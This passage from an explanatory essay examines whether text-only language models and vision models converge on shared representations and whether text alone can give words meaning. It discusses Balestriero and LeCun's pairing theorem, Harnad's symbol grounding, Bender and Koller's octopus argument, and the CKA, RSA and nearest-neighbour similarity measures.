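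The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, each of which has its own record in every modality. Training must pair any two given states as often in one modality, such as photographs, as in another, such as text. The best solution must be unique up to a rotation, and each encoder (the network that turns inputs into vectors) must reach it.

If each photograph and each text is labeled with the number of its state, the two training problems become the same, because the objective depends only on which states form pairs and what vectors they get. The image encoder and the text encoder therefore have the same best solutions. If those solutions differ from each other only by rotations, the two encoders have the same kernel, because a rotation leaves the kernel unchanged.

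The weather table shows when the best encoding is unique. Suppose an encoder can assign only one number to each kind of weather, and the numbers must have mean 0 and variance 1. The best choice is 0.72 for rain, 0.72 for wind and −1.39 for sun, or the same numbers with the signs reversed. On this scale the two members of a true pair have a correlation of 0.73. A scale that separated rain from wind would have a correlation of only 0.30. If the two correlations were equal, neither scale would be better, and the image encoder might learn one while the text encoder learned the other. Balestriero and LeCun therefore require a gap between the weakest distinction an encoder keeps and the strongest one it drops.

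In this example, the agreement would hold even with the diarist's "bad weather", because the diary leads to the same scale, with 0.72 for bad weather and −1.39 for sun. But an image encoder with a second entry would use it to separate rain from wind, and the text encoder would have nothing to match it. The theorem does not cover such losses, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real modalities are lossy.

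They do prove a bound for modalities whose training pairs differ. Let D be the overall difference between the two tables of pair frequencies, after adjusting for how common each state is, and let δ be the gap just described. Then

misalignment ≤ 2√2 × D / δ

where misalignment is the typical distance between the two encoders' vectors for the same state, after the best rotation. Well-separated distinctions are thus safer than those near the cut-off, which fits the survival of coarse structure. The guarantee is loose, though. In 300 randomly generated worlds the actual misalignment was never more than 18 per cent of the bound. In the weather example, where δ is 0.43, the bound exceeds the largest possible misalignment once D passes about 0.21.

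### Good pairs and bad pairs

In practice, a scene has many possible captions and photographs. One person writes "two kids kicking a ball" and another writes "a game of soccer in the park". Balestriero and LeCun call a caption's wording and a photograph's viewpoint nuisances because each varies independently of the scene and has no counterpart in the other modality.

Two captions of the same scene by different people make a good training pair because they share only the scene, so an encoder that gives them similar vectors has to ignore the wording. Two fragments of the same caption make a bad pair because they also share wording. An encoder has a limited number of vector entries and fills them with the features that pairs share most reliably. If a feature of the wording is shared more reliably than the weakest scene feature that would otherwise fit, the encoder gives at least one entry to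 wording, and no rotation can match that entry to anything in an image model.

Next-token prediction resembles training on bad pairs. Its objective has one term that pulls the vector for a text towards the vector of the token that follows, and another that keeps it from moving towards all tokens at once. Each pair is a prefix and its continuation, which come from the same document and so share its author's style as well as its subject. A language model that ignored the style would predict worse, much as Doshi and colleagues' models needed the surface details of their languages. Next-token training also pulls together texts with the same next token, but when that token is a very common word, the texts can describe any kind of scene.

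Balestriero and LeCun present this last step as a heuristic, because their proof assumes a single encoder for both members of a pair, while a language model has separate vectors for contexts and next tokens. They tested it on Flickr photographs with five human captions each. They trained the same text network in three ways and estimated how much of its 32 main directions depended on the scene rather than the particular caption. The share was 80 per cent with pairs of captions, 66 per cent with fragments of one caption and 61 per cent with next-token prediction.

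### What the experiments found

The larger experiments used the texts of up to 940 million web images. Each image had its alt-text, the short description in the web page's code, and two captions from LLaVA, a model that describes images. Different texts for the same image formed good pairs. Balestriero and LeCun then compared the text encoders with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, using the same benchmark of Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The score is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all items.

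| Text model | Training | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, 109 million parameters | Good pairs, 900 million samples | 0.184 |
| JEPA, 109 million parameters | Good pairs, 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
| JEPA, 109 million parameters | Bad pairs, 900 million samples | 0.088 |
| Same network | Next-token prediction, 900 million samples | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion parameters | Large language model | 0.154 |
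| Llama-3-70B, 70 billion parameters | Large language model | 0.151 |

When trained on good pairs, the small network needed 42 times fewer samples to reach about the same score as next-token prediction (21.6 million instead of 900 million). Each good-pair sample contains three texts, so it needed 14 times less text. With 900 million samples, it surpassed a language model more than 600 times its size. The same encoder also did well at matching images to captions without paired examples.

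The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is striking but hard to interpret, because the small network trained entirely on texts that accompany images and the large one did not. The comparison between 0.184 and 0.111 is more informative, since the network and the texts were the same. But Balestriero and LeCun tuned the settings only for the good-pair method, which they helped develop. A fourth run, with a different weight on the term that spreads the vectors out, scored only 0.121, and they chose the weight for the other large runs after getting that result. Still, the average of all four runs is 0.168, well above the 0.111 for next-token prediction on the same texts.

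They also trained image encoders on video clips, pairing either different frames of a clip or different crops of one frame. The image and text encoders scored 0.067 when both trained on good pairs, and 0.039 when both trained on bad pairs. But DINOv2, which trained on crops, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). Two models can therefore agree partly because they trained on the same kind of pairs, and not because either is closer to the world.

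### Is a pairing information about the world?

The good-pair text encoder never processes a pixel, but images determine which texts are paired. In the Flickr data, the paired texts are descriptions of the same photograph by five people. In the web data, they are an image's alt-text and LLaVA's captions for it, and LLaVA processes the image through CLIP. In the theorem, an encoder can learn how the states of the world are related only from the table of pairs. Whether "two kids kicking a ball" and "a game of soccer in the park" can fit one scene depends on how words apply to the world, and nothing in a set of unsorted sentences marks that they can. On this view, the encoder succeeds because its training texts were already matched using images.

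Balestriero and LeCun reply with a control experiment in which they gave next-token prediction the same information by training it on two captions of one photograph, one after the other. Its score against an image encoder trained on the same photographs rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the good-pair encoder reached 0.062. Since both had the same information, they attribute the difference to the objective. A defender of plain text could argue that plain text already contains many unlabelled pairs, since thousands of people write about the same football match or city. If a large language model can find these pairs, labelling them reduces the training data needed but adds no information that text lacks.

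The control experiment shows that the pairing isn't enough for next-token prediction, but it doesn't show that the good-pair encoder could do without it. Another test suggests that it couldn't. Replacing LLaVA's captions with paraphrases of the alt-text, written by a language model with no access to the image, lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Part of that drop must come from the texts themselves, because LLaVA's captions describe what is visible more literally than alt-text does, and they improved the bad-pair encoder's score too.

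One comparison uses the same texts for 50 million images and varies how they are paired. With two LLaVA captions per image, good pairs scored 0.096 on the Wikipedia benchmark and bad pairs 0.092, almost no difference, although good pairs retrieved more of the right captions for Flickr photographs (39 against 33 per cent). With the alt-text included, good pairs scored 0.125 and bad pairs 0.063. Pairing therefore helped much on the Wikipedia benchmark only when it connected what a web page's author wrote with a description of the picture beside it, and that connection came from the picture.

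The pairing thus provides limited information about the world. It shows that two descriptions fit the same scene, but not how the scene looks. Plain text contains such facts implicitly at best. The results are good evidence that a network can extract from words much of the structure it shares with vision models, if it is given which descriptions belong together. They are weaker evidence about language prediction alone, for which neither this theorem nor the older ones guarantee agreement with a vision model.

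## Why do critics say that text alone cannot give words their meaning?

Many critics would still object if someone proved that next-token prediction always leads to the same kernel as training on images. A kernel records how words relate to one another, and these critics hold that a model cannot learn what any word is about from relations among words alone, however complete they are.

### The Chinese dictionary

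*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) discusses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, then the most successful approach to AI. These rules depend only on a symbol's shape, as the steps of long division depend only on which digits are where. People can interpret the symbols as referring to horses or chess moves, but the interpretation comes from the people. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

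In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The person could produce replies that a native speaker would accept. The person would still not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either.

Harnad's example is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. If you know no Chinese, looking up a word only gives you more words to look up. He thought that someone who already speaks another language might work out some of the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but only by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. He thought the task was impossible for someone learning a first language. In a footnote, he added that it would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese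 literature, including every computer program. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the amount of text, although he supports this by appealing to intuition rather than with a proof.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad aimed his symbol grounding problem only at symbolic AI, while Searle's argument covered neural networks too. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, but the networks he had in mind would receive sensory input. A text-only model receives only tokens, for which the token "horse" is as arbitrary as a Chinese character is to someone who can't read Chinese.

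Harnad's solution starts with what he called iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on a system's sensors. By comparing these copies, the system can judge how alike two horses look. To recognize a horse as a horse, it also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to pick out these features from examples, with feedback on their names. The word "horse" would then name something the system can recognize through its sensors.

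Other words can be built from these. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, the description "horse with stripes" is enough to ground "zebra", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognize one at first sight. Harnad argued that meaning requires both the link to the senses and the ability to combine names into statements. The sensory parts have no meaning by themselves, so an internal copy of a horse's shape does not mean "horse", just as a photograph of a horse in a camera does not.

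He also limited the problem to models of the mind. He saw no reason to demand that a program's symbols have a meaning of their own if the program does everything its users want without grounding.

### How many words need grounding?

The zebra example raises the question of how many words a person must learn the way they learn "horse" before definitions can supply the rest. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, worked this out for four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word to the words it helps define, and left out grammatical words such as "if" and "not".

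An invented dictionary of six words shows the method. It defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big", "person" as "human", "human" as "person", "giant" as "big person" and "dwarf" as "small person". No definition uses "giant" or "dwarf", so we can remove both without making any other word harder to define. What remains when no more words can be removed this way is called the Kernel, which here is the other four words. They form two circles, because "big" and "small" define each other, as do "person" and "human". Anyone who learns one word from each circle by other means can learn the remaining four words from the definitions. The smallest grounding set therefore has two words, and there are four such sets.

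| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5 per cent of the words or slightly fewer would be enough to define all the others. These figures are approximate because the researchers used only the first meaning of each word, ignored word order, and could only approximate the smallest set for the two larger dictionaries. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, also found a Kernel of about 10 per cent, but its smallest sets were about half the size of the Kernel, compared with less than a fifth in the later study. Kernel words also tend to be ones that people use often and learn young.

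On Harnad's view, a person with a thousand or so grounded words could in principle learn the rest of the vocabulary by reading, except for words for new sensations, such as an unfamiliar smell. His objection is therefore compatible with the view that text contains most of what there is to learn about how words relate. Huh and colleagues similarly expect that a few paired examples would be enough to connect a language model to images. But Harnad holds that until some words are linked to things outside the text, none of the words has any meaning for the system.

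*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a published dialogue with GPT-4, argues that a definition can ground a new word only for a learner who already knows what the words in the definition refer to. Harnad holds that GPT-4 has no such words to start from, so definitions give it no grounding. It can still explain "zebra" to a person who knows horses and stripes, just as a printed dictionary can. Harnad admits that he is surprised by how well GPT-4 performs and that nobody can fully explain it. One of his guesses is that, across enough text, the form of sentences partly resembles what they describe. This is close to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and it shows that someone can accept that language and the world share some structure and still deny that text alone grounds words.

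Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, called the performance of language models "cheating" because they draw on an enormous amount of text written by people whose own words are grounded. He now stresses action, which he had set aside in 1990. He argues that a system must be able to do the right thing with the things its words name, and learn from its mistakes, so giving it a camera would not be enough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also defends the argument, restating it in similar terms as a constraint on general intelligence.

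### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, directed a similar argument at language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands. Meaning is the relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to achieve. In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) such that a speaker can use e to convey i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

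These critics distinguish a speaker's intent from conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whenever people use it. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat, and the listener has to work this out from the conventional meaning and the situation. Both kinds of meaning connect language to something outside it. A speaker's intent is about things such as coats, and a conventional meaning must be something people can check against a world.

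In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

As long as A sends small talk, O does well, because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and a reply only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B's version turned out. O can't build one because it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. Instead, it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to messages about mangos and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear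 attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O fails here because a useful answer requires connecting words with real sticks and bears.

The critics also propose two narrower tests. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then asked how many dogs in one of the photographs are jumping. The critics agree that these tests are unfair, since the training data lacks what a model would need to pass. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies that the data in the second test could be enough, because models with matching kernels could in principle link the text to the photographs.

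Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...". This applies to any amount of text, since the octopus in their thought experiment can listen indefinitely, but not to systems that also learn from other signals, such as photographs paired with text or sentences that people have labelled as following from one another. They accept that a text-only model learns a useful "reflection" of meaning, including which words are similar.

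Part of the critics' claim follows from the definitions. If meaning is a relation to something outside the text, the text does not contain it. But learners can sometimes infer what they never observe, as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Bender and Koller's argument therefore also requires that intents can't be reconstructed from the forms they produce. They call such reconstruction hopeless without a way to test guesses about intents, and they support this mainly with the thought experiments.

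Critics also cite findings that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learned words better when an adult was paying attention to the same object. These findings suggest that interaction matters for children. They are weaker evidence that learning language requires sensory input, because television already provides pictures and sound.

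### Tests that models now pass

In their appendix, Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a text-only model released by OpenAI in 2019. Its output included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they gave it "Three plus five equals", its continuations included seven, six and ten. They argued that "any pure LM", not just GPT-2, would be unable to solve this kind of problem.

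That prediction failed the same year, when GPT-3, also trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers with almost no errors after seeing a few examples. Current chatbots handle the sum easily, give sensible advice about bears, and can often work out what a short program will print. But most of them were also trained on images and with reinforcement learning, so GPT-3 is the clearer counterexample.

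A correct answer does not show that the system understands what the words are about. Searle's argument assumes that the person in the room answers perfectly. Bender and Koller likewise say that if models trained on unpaired text in two languages could translate as well as ordinary translation systems, the lesson might be that good translation does not require understanding. A defender of their argument could say the same of advice about bears, since an octopus that had intercepted enough written advice from people who have met bears could pass it on without knowing what a bear is.

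Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it can't connect its words to the world. Each test that such a system passes makes this prediction less plausible. If critics respond to every success by saying that the task didn't require meaning, they may be able to keep their claim about meaning, but they can no longer use it to predict what text-only models can do.

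### What assertions reveal

Computer code often contains statements like "assert x == 3", which check that two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions they expect to be true, so the assertions reveal something about what the expressions mean. Ordinary sentences can do this too, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner could work out about meaning from any number of such statements.

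They imagined an oracle that correctly answers any question like "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" The learner may ask a finite number of questions about each expression, and must then write down a representation of it. The learner succeeds if the representations alone are enough to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur.

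The learner can always succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, from the shortest up, and asks whether each one equals the given expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position in the list. For both "2+2" and "3+1" it stops at "4", so the two get the same representation.

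When the value of an expression depends on context, a learner may be unable to work out its meaning from the oracle's answers. Suppose a family of languages differ only in a secret value, M, which is either a whole number or infinity. In each language, a program can set a number n and then print whether n is less than M. The learner has to decide whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True", which it does only if M is infinite. Say the learner tries various values of n up to a million, and the oracle says that the two match each time. M may be infinite, but it may also be 1,000,001, in which case they no longer match once n reaches 1,000,001. The answers so far are the same in both cases, so the learner produces the same representations, which will be wrong in one of the two languages. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because M could always be a finite number larger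 than every n the learner has tried.

This result holds only if the learner must never make a mistake, n has no upper limit, and the learner does not know M in advance. If n could not exceed a million, about twenty questions would be enough to find M, because each one can halve the range in which M might lie. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code. The difficulty is not limited to text, because someone who could run the program only a finite number of times could not rule out a larger M either.

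A learner that has assigned the same position to "2+2" and "3+1" has captured that they are equal, but it cannot determine from the list that they refer to the number four, or to numbers at all. This limit on the positive result matters more for grounding, because even a complete record of which expressions have the same value only relates expressions to one another.

Experiments with language models fit the theory. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained models on formulas in an artificial logical language without giving them the formulas' values. The models could consistently evaluate and compare formulas when the language was strongly transparent. Removing the transparency while keeping everything else the same substantially reduced performance.

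William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen found a more favourable result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so "Ann has a beagle" entails "Ann has a dog". A speaker who avoids redundancy would not say the second sentence after the first, because it would add no more information than repeating a sentence. The researchers therefore compare how likely "Ann has a dog" is after "Ann has a beagle" with how likely it is after itself, correcting for the chance that the text stops. They prove that, for speakers who follow their model of informative communication, the corrected values are equal if and only if the entailment holds. An ideal language model gives all these probabilities, so one could in principle use its predictions to identify every entailment.

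In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill and another group of colleagues tried a similar test on existing language models. It detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They attributed this partly to people restating things when they explain them, which makes real speakers more repetitive than the theory assumes. So text contains information about what follows from what, and models learn some of it. This counts against the idea that form reveals nothing about conventional meaning, but a model can't learn from that information which animals "beagle" refers to.

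### Replies to the objection

Critics who say that language models don't understand language often combine several complaints. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the argument that meaning can't be learned from form, the worry that a model's words lack a link to their referents, and the point that models have no intention to communicate. A reply to one of these may not answer the others. The worry about referents is the hardest to answer, because critics can grant that a model may learn every relation among words, including all equivalences and entailments, and still deny that this makes the words refer to anything.

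In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, including the inferences it supports. They reply to the critics that most of a word's meaning does not come from reference. "Dragon", for example, means something although there are no dragons, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. Piantadosi and Hill add that a conceptual role depends on how a system's internal states are related, so nobody can rule one out from the training data alone. If they are right, Bender and Koller can't settle a priori whether text alone can give words their meaning.

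The view that a word gets much of its meaning from its role among other words is convincing for words like "bachelor" or "therefore", where knowing the role seems close to knowing the meaning. Bender and Koller anticipated this argument and replied that relations among forms leave out the main purpose of language, which is to convey intents about something other than language. The problem is clearest with pairs like "left" and "right". People on a mirror image of the Earth could write exactly the same books as we do but use "left" for the side we call right. A model trained on their books would be identical to one trained on ours, so the two words would have the same roles in both models, but their referents would be reversed. Piantadosi and Hill can say that the model has much of the meaning of "left", but the word's role alone does not determine which side it refers to.

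Some philosophers dispute the gap between symbols and meanings. Havlík argues that even a program that follows purely formal rules must identify each symbol as the symbol it is, which he counts as minimal semantic content. But identifying the word "coconut" is a different ability from picking out coconuts, and Harnad never doubted that machines can identify symbols. *Understanding AI* (2024) concludes from several philosophical theories of meaning that language models already have an elementary semantic grounding, and notes that large bodies of text somehow mirror the world. That would explain why a model's structure is accurate, but not by itself why its words refer, since the mirror-image Earth has books that mirror it just as well.

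In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick argues that it is too early to dismiss large language models as accounts of human language, because the answer depends on their internal representations, not on their training data or test scores. She suggests that a model might learn the structure of concepts from text first and connect it to the world afterwards. This challenges Harnad's claim that grounding has to be built from the bottom up. If a model can learn the relations among a hundred thousand words before anyone links a thousand of them to things, the grounded words don't have to come first. Harnad could accept that and still say that the words had no meaning for the model until someone made the links. Pavlick's argument gives a reason to think that text-only models are easy to ground, but it doesn't show that they are already grounded.

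In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers questions the premise that thinking requires senses. He discusses the medieval philosopher Avicenna's "floating man", a person created fully formed in a void, without any sensations, who would still know that he exists. Chalmers argues that such pure thinkers are possible and could think about themselves or mathematics, for example. If so, a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it can't think or understand, though Chalmers does not infer from this that current models do.

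The floating man argument works against the claim that thought requires senses. It is weaker against Harnad, whose problem concerns words for things that one can recognize and act on. Contact with the world seems least necessary for thinking about one's own existence or arithmetic, so a floating man who can think about prime numbers may still be unable to think about coconuts. A language model differs from him because its training text comes from people who have held and eaten coconuts. Whether its words can inherit their reference from that text depends on whether reference can pass along a chain of causes, as some philosophers believe it does between people.

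## How is agreement between language and vision models measured, and what was first found?

Researchers can measure whether a text-only model's vectors are arranged like those of a vision model, though whether the model's words refer to anything is a philosophical question. Huh and colleagues published such measurements in 2024 alongside the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and much of the later work copies or disputes their method.

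### One kernel from images, another from captions

A text-only model can't process a photograph, and a model trained only on images can't process a sentence. Researchers get around this with paired data, such as images with captions. They give the vision model the images and the language model the captions, in the same order. If xᵢ is the i-th image and yᵢ is its caption, the two kernels are

K_image(i, j) = f_image(xᵢ) · f_image(xⱼ)

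K_text(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ) · f_text(yⱼ)

Row 3, column 8 of the first table shows how similarly the vision model represents the third and eighth images. The same cell of the second table shows how similarly the language model represents their captions. The researcher uses the pairing of images and captions to match the rows, but neither model trains on it. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare a brain region with a computer model, as *Representational geometry* explains.

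Models produce many internal vectors for each input, so researchers must also choose which ones to compare. Huh and colleagues averaged a language model's vectors over all the tokens of a caption, separately at each layer. For images, they used the class token, an extra token whose vector summarizes the whole image. They also tried the vector of the caption's last token, which a language model uses to predict what comes next, but found no strong agreement with vision models.

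### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

To compare two kernels, Huh and colleagues mainly used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Balestriero and LeCun later adopted. For each item i, let N_image(i) be the k other items whose images are closest to its own in the vision model, and N_text(i) the k items whose captions are closest in the language model. The score is the average overlap of the two sets:

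score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Suppose there are only four image-caption pairs, and the models assign them these invented vectors:

| Item | Vision model | Language model | Nearest in vision | Nearest in language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −3) | (2, −2) | kitten | kitten |
| kitten | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | puppy | cat |
| puppy | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | kitten | kitten |
| truck | (−6, 0) | (−6, 0) | kitten | kitten |

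In both models, the first number separates animals from vehicles, and the second arranges the animals. The kitten's nearest neighbour is the puppy in the vision model and the cat in the language model. The other three items have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score with k = 1 is 0.75. The truck counts as an agreement even though nothing else in the set is much like it, because every item has a nearest neighbour, however distant.

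Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so each item had 1,023 possible neighbours. If the two models were unrelated, each of the vision model's ten neighbours would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among the language model's ten, and the expected score would be about 0.01. Their highest score was 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, about sixteen times as many as expected by chance.

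The score does not reflect the order of the k neighbours, their exact distances, or anything about the items outside the two sets. It also varies with k. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. On the 1,024 pairs, they got 0.135 with k = 10 and 0.058 with k = 1.

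### CKA and RSA

Two other measures use the whole kernel. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, first shifts each model's vectors so that they average zero. It then multiplies the matching entries of the two kernels, K and L, adds up the products, and divides by a term that makes the score 1 when the kernels are identical:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) × L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

The vectors in the example already average zero. The numerator is 2,425 and the denominator is 2,500, so CKA is 0.97, although the models differ on the kitten. The contrast between the animals and the truck contributes 2,304 of the 2,425, and the arrangement of the animals contributes only 121. Even if the two arrangements of the animals were uncorrelated, CKA would be 0.92.

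*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, shows that CKA by design weights each direction of variation in proportion to how much of the variation it explains. CKA is therefore most sensitive to coarse structure. Rotating a representation or changing its overall scale doesn't affect CKA, but stretching a single direction does.

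Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure ignoring every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between models once their vectors have as many independent directions as there are items. OpenLLaMA-3B's vectors have 3,200 entries, so a set of 1,024 captions could easily be too small. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten networks with the same design from different random starting points and tested how well each measure identified corresponding layers. CKA was right 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for the best older measure.

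CKA scores are inflated when the sample is small. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score is above zero even for unrelated models, and that it rises with the number of vector entries relative to the number of items. The chance level of the neighbour score, by contrast, depends only on k and the number of items.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of items in each model, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Of the six distances in the example, the three between animals are smaller than the three between an animal and the truck in both models, but the order within each group differs. The vision model's shortest distance is from kitten to puppy, and the language model's is from cat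 to kitten. The rank correlation is 0.89.

RSA uses only the ranking of the distances, so it ignores how much longer one distance is than the next. It depends on the order of all the distances, including those between unrelated items. A set of 1,024 items has 523,776 pairs, and only a small fraction of them are close neighbours. Two models could therefore agree on which items are closest and still have a low RSA score.

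The same two invented models score 0.75, 0.97 and 0.89, so scores on different measures can't be compared directly.

### Vision models compared with one another

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset. They didn't need captions because all the models could process the same images. Seventeen of the models were vision transformers of various sizes. Most of the others were smaller networks trained on different image collections, some of them synthetic, and one was an untrained network with random parameters.

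To measure competence, the researchers tested each model on 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best performance among the 78. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another than weaker models did, which fits the Anna Karenina scenario. But the comparison didn't involve language, and it can't show that competence itself produced the agreement, because the models also differed in design, size and training data.

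### Language models compared with vision models

For the main experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images and captions from a Wikipedia dataset. The language models came from three openly available families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were transformers trained in five ways:

- sorting images into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection
- filling in hidden parts of images
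- DINOv2's method, which uses no labels or captions
- matching images with captions, as in CLIP
- CLIP's method followed by further training on ImageNet categories.

Each language model's prediction score was 1 minus the average number of bits it would need to encode each byte of a separate collection of web text. Agreement with the vision models rose almost linearly with this score. More capable vision models also agreed more with the language models.

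CLIP models scored higher than the others, as expected from their training on captions. Their scores fell after further training on ImageNet categories, so some of their agreement with language models depended on what they had learned from captions. But agreement also rose for vision models that had never trained on captions, which matters more for the hypothesis.

Huh and colleagues then tested whether language models that agree more with vision models also do better on language tasks. They added newer language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and compared each model's agreement with the vision model DINOv2 to its scores on two tests. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, rose roughly in a straight line with agreement. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, also rose with agreement, but the rise resembled a sudden emergence of ability.

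Language models that agree more with vision models were predicted to do better at other tasks, because a more accurate representation of reality should help with many of them. The results fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence that greater agreement reflects greater accuracy. Language models with more parameters and more training text tend to do better at almost everything, so agreement with vision models and skill at mathematics could both rise with scale without either contributing to the other.

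The caption experiment is more direct, because it changes the text and keeps the images the same. Huh and colleagues took photographs with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten each description to various lengths. Average agreement between language and vision models rose with caption length. A low score on ordinary captions may therefore be partly due to what the captions leave out.

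### A concurrent result with CKA

Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, using a different measure, CKA. They compared vision models with separately trained sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. On 5,000 images and captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, DINOv2 and a sentence encoder based on the language model RoBERTa scored 0.72. Some separately trained pairs scored comparably to CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together.

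They then mismatched images and captions. The score fell to 0.46 when 20 per cent of the items were shuffled, and to 0.01 when all of them were. The 0.72 therefore depends on which caption goes with which image, and isn't just a result of using large vectors.

Among vision models trained on the same version of ImageNet, every model trained with human category labels scored higher than every model trained on images alone. These labels are words, so language can influence a vision model through them even without captions. DINOv2 is a better test because it was trained without labels or captions.

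The 0.72 is weaker evidence about next-token prediction because the sentence encoders were trained first to fill in missing words and then to give similar vectors to sentences that belonged together. The second step resembles Balestriero and LeCun's training on good pairs. Maniparambil and colleagues did not study GPT-type models because it isn't obvious how to get a single vector for a sentence from them, but Huh and colleagues did so by averaging over tokens.

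### What does a score of 0.16 mean?

Several choices in the main experiment affect the score, and later researchers have disputed all of them.

Huh and colleagues didn't know in advance which layers would agree, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. If one model has 12 layers and the other has 30, there are 360 scores. The highest of many scores tends to be above average even if the models are unrelated, and Gröger and colleagues point out that deeper models produce more scores. Since larger language models are usually deeper, this could account for part of the rise in agreement as language models become more capable.

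A set of 1,024 varied Wikipedia images may include only a few vehicles. Two models can then both choose a truck as the nearest neighbour of a car because the set contains no better match. Koepke and colleagues argue that the score therefore measures mainly coarse structure, and they repeated the test with far larger sets.

Images and captions were matched one to one, as in the idealized world of the PMI derivation. Most real collections of images and text are not matched this way.

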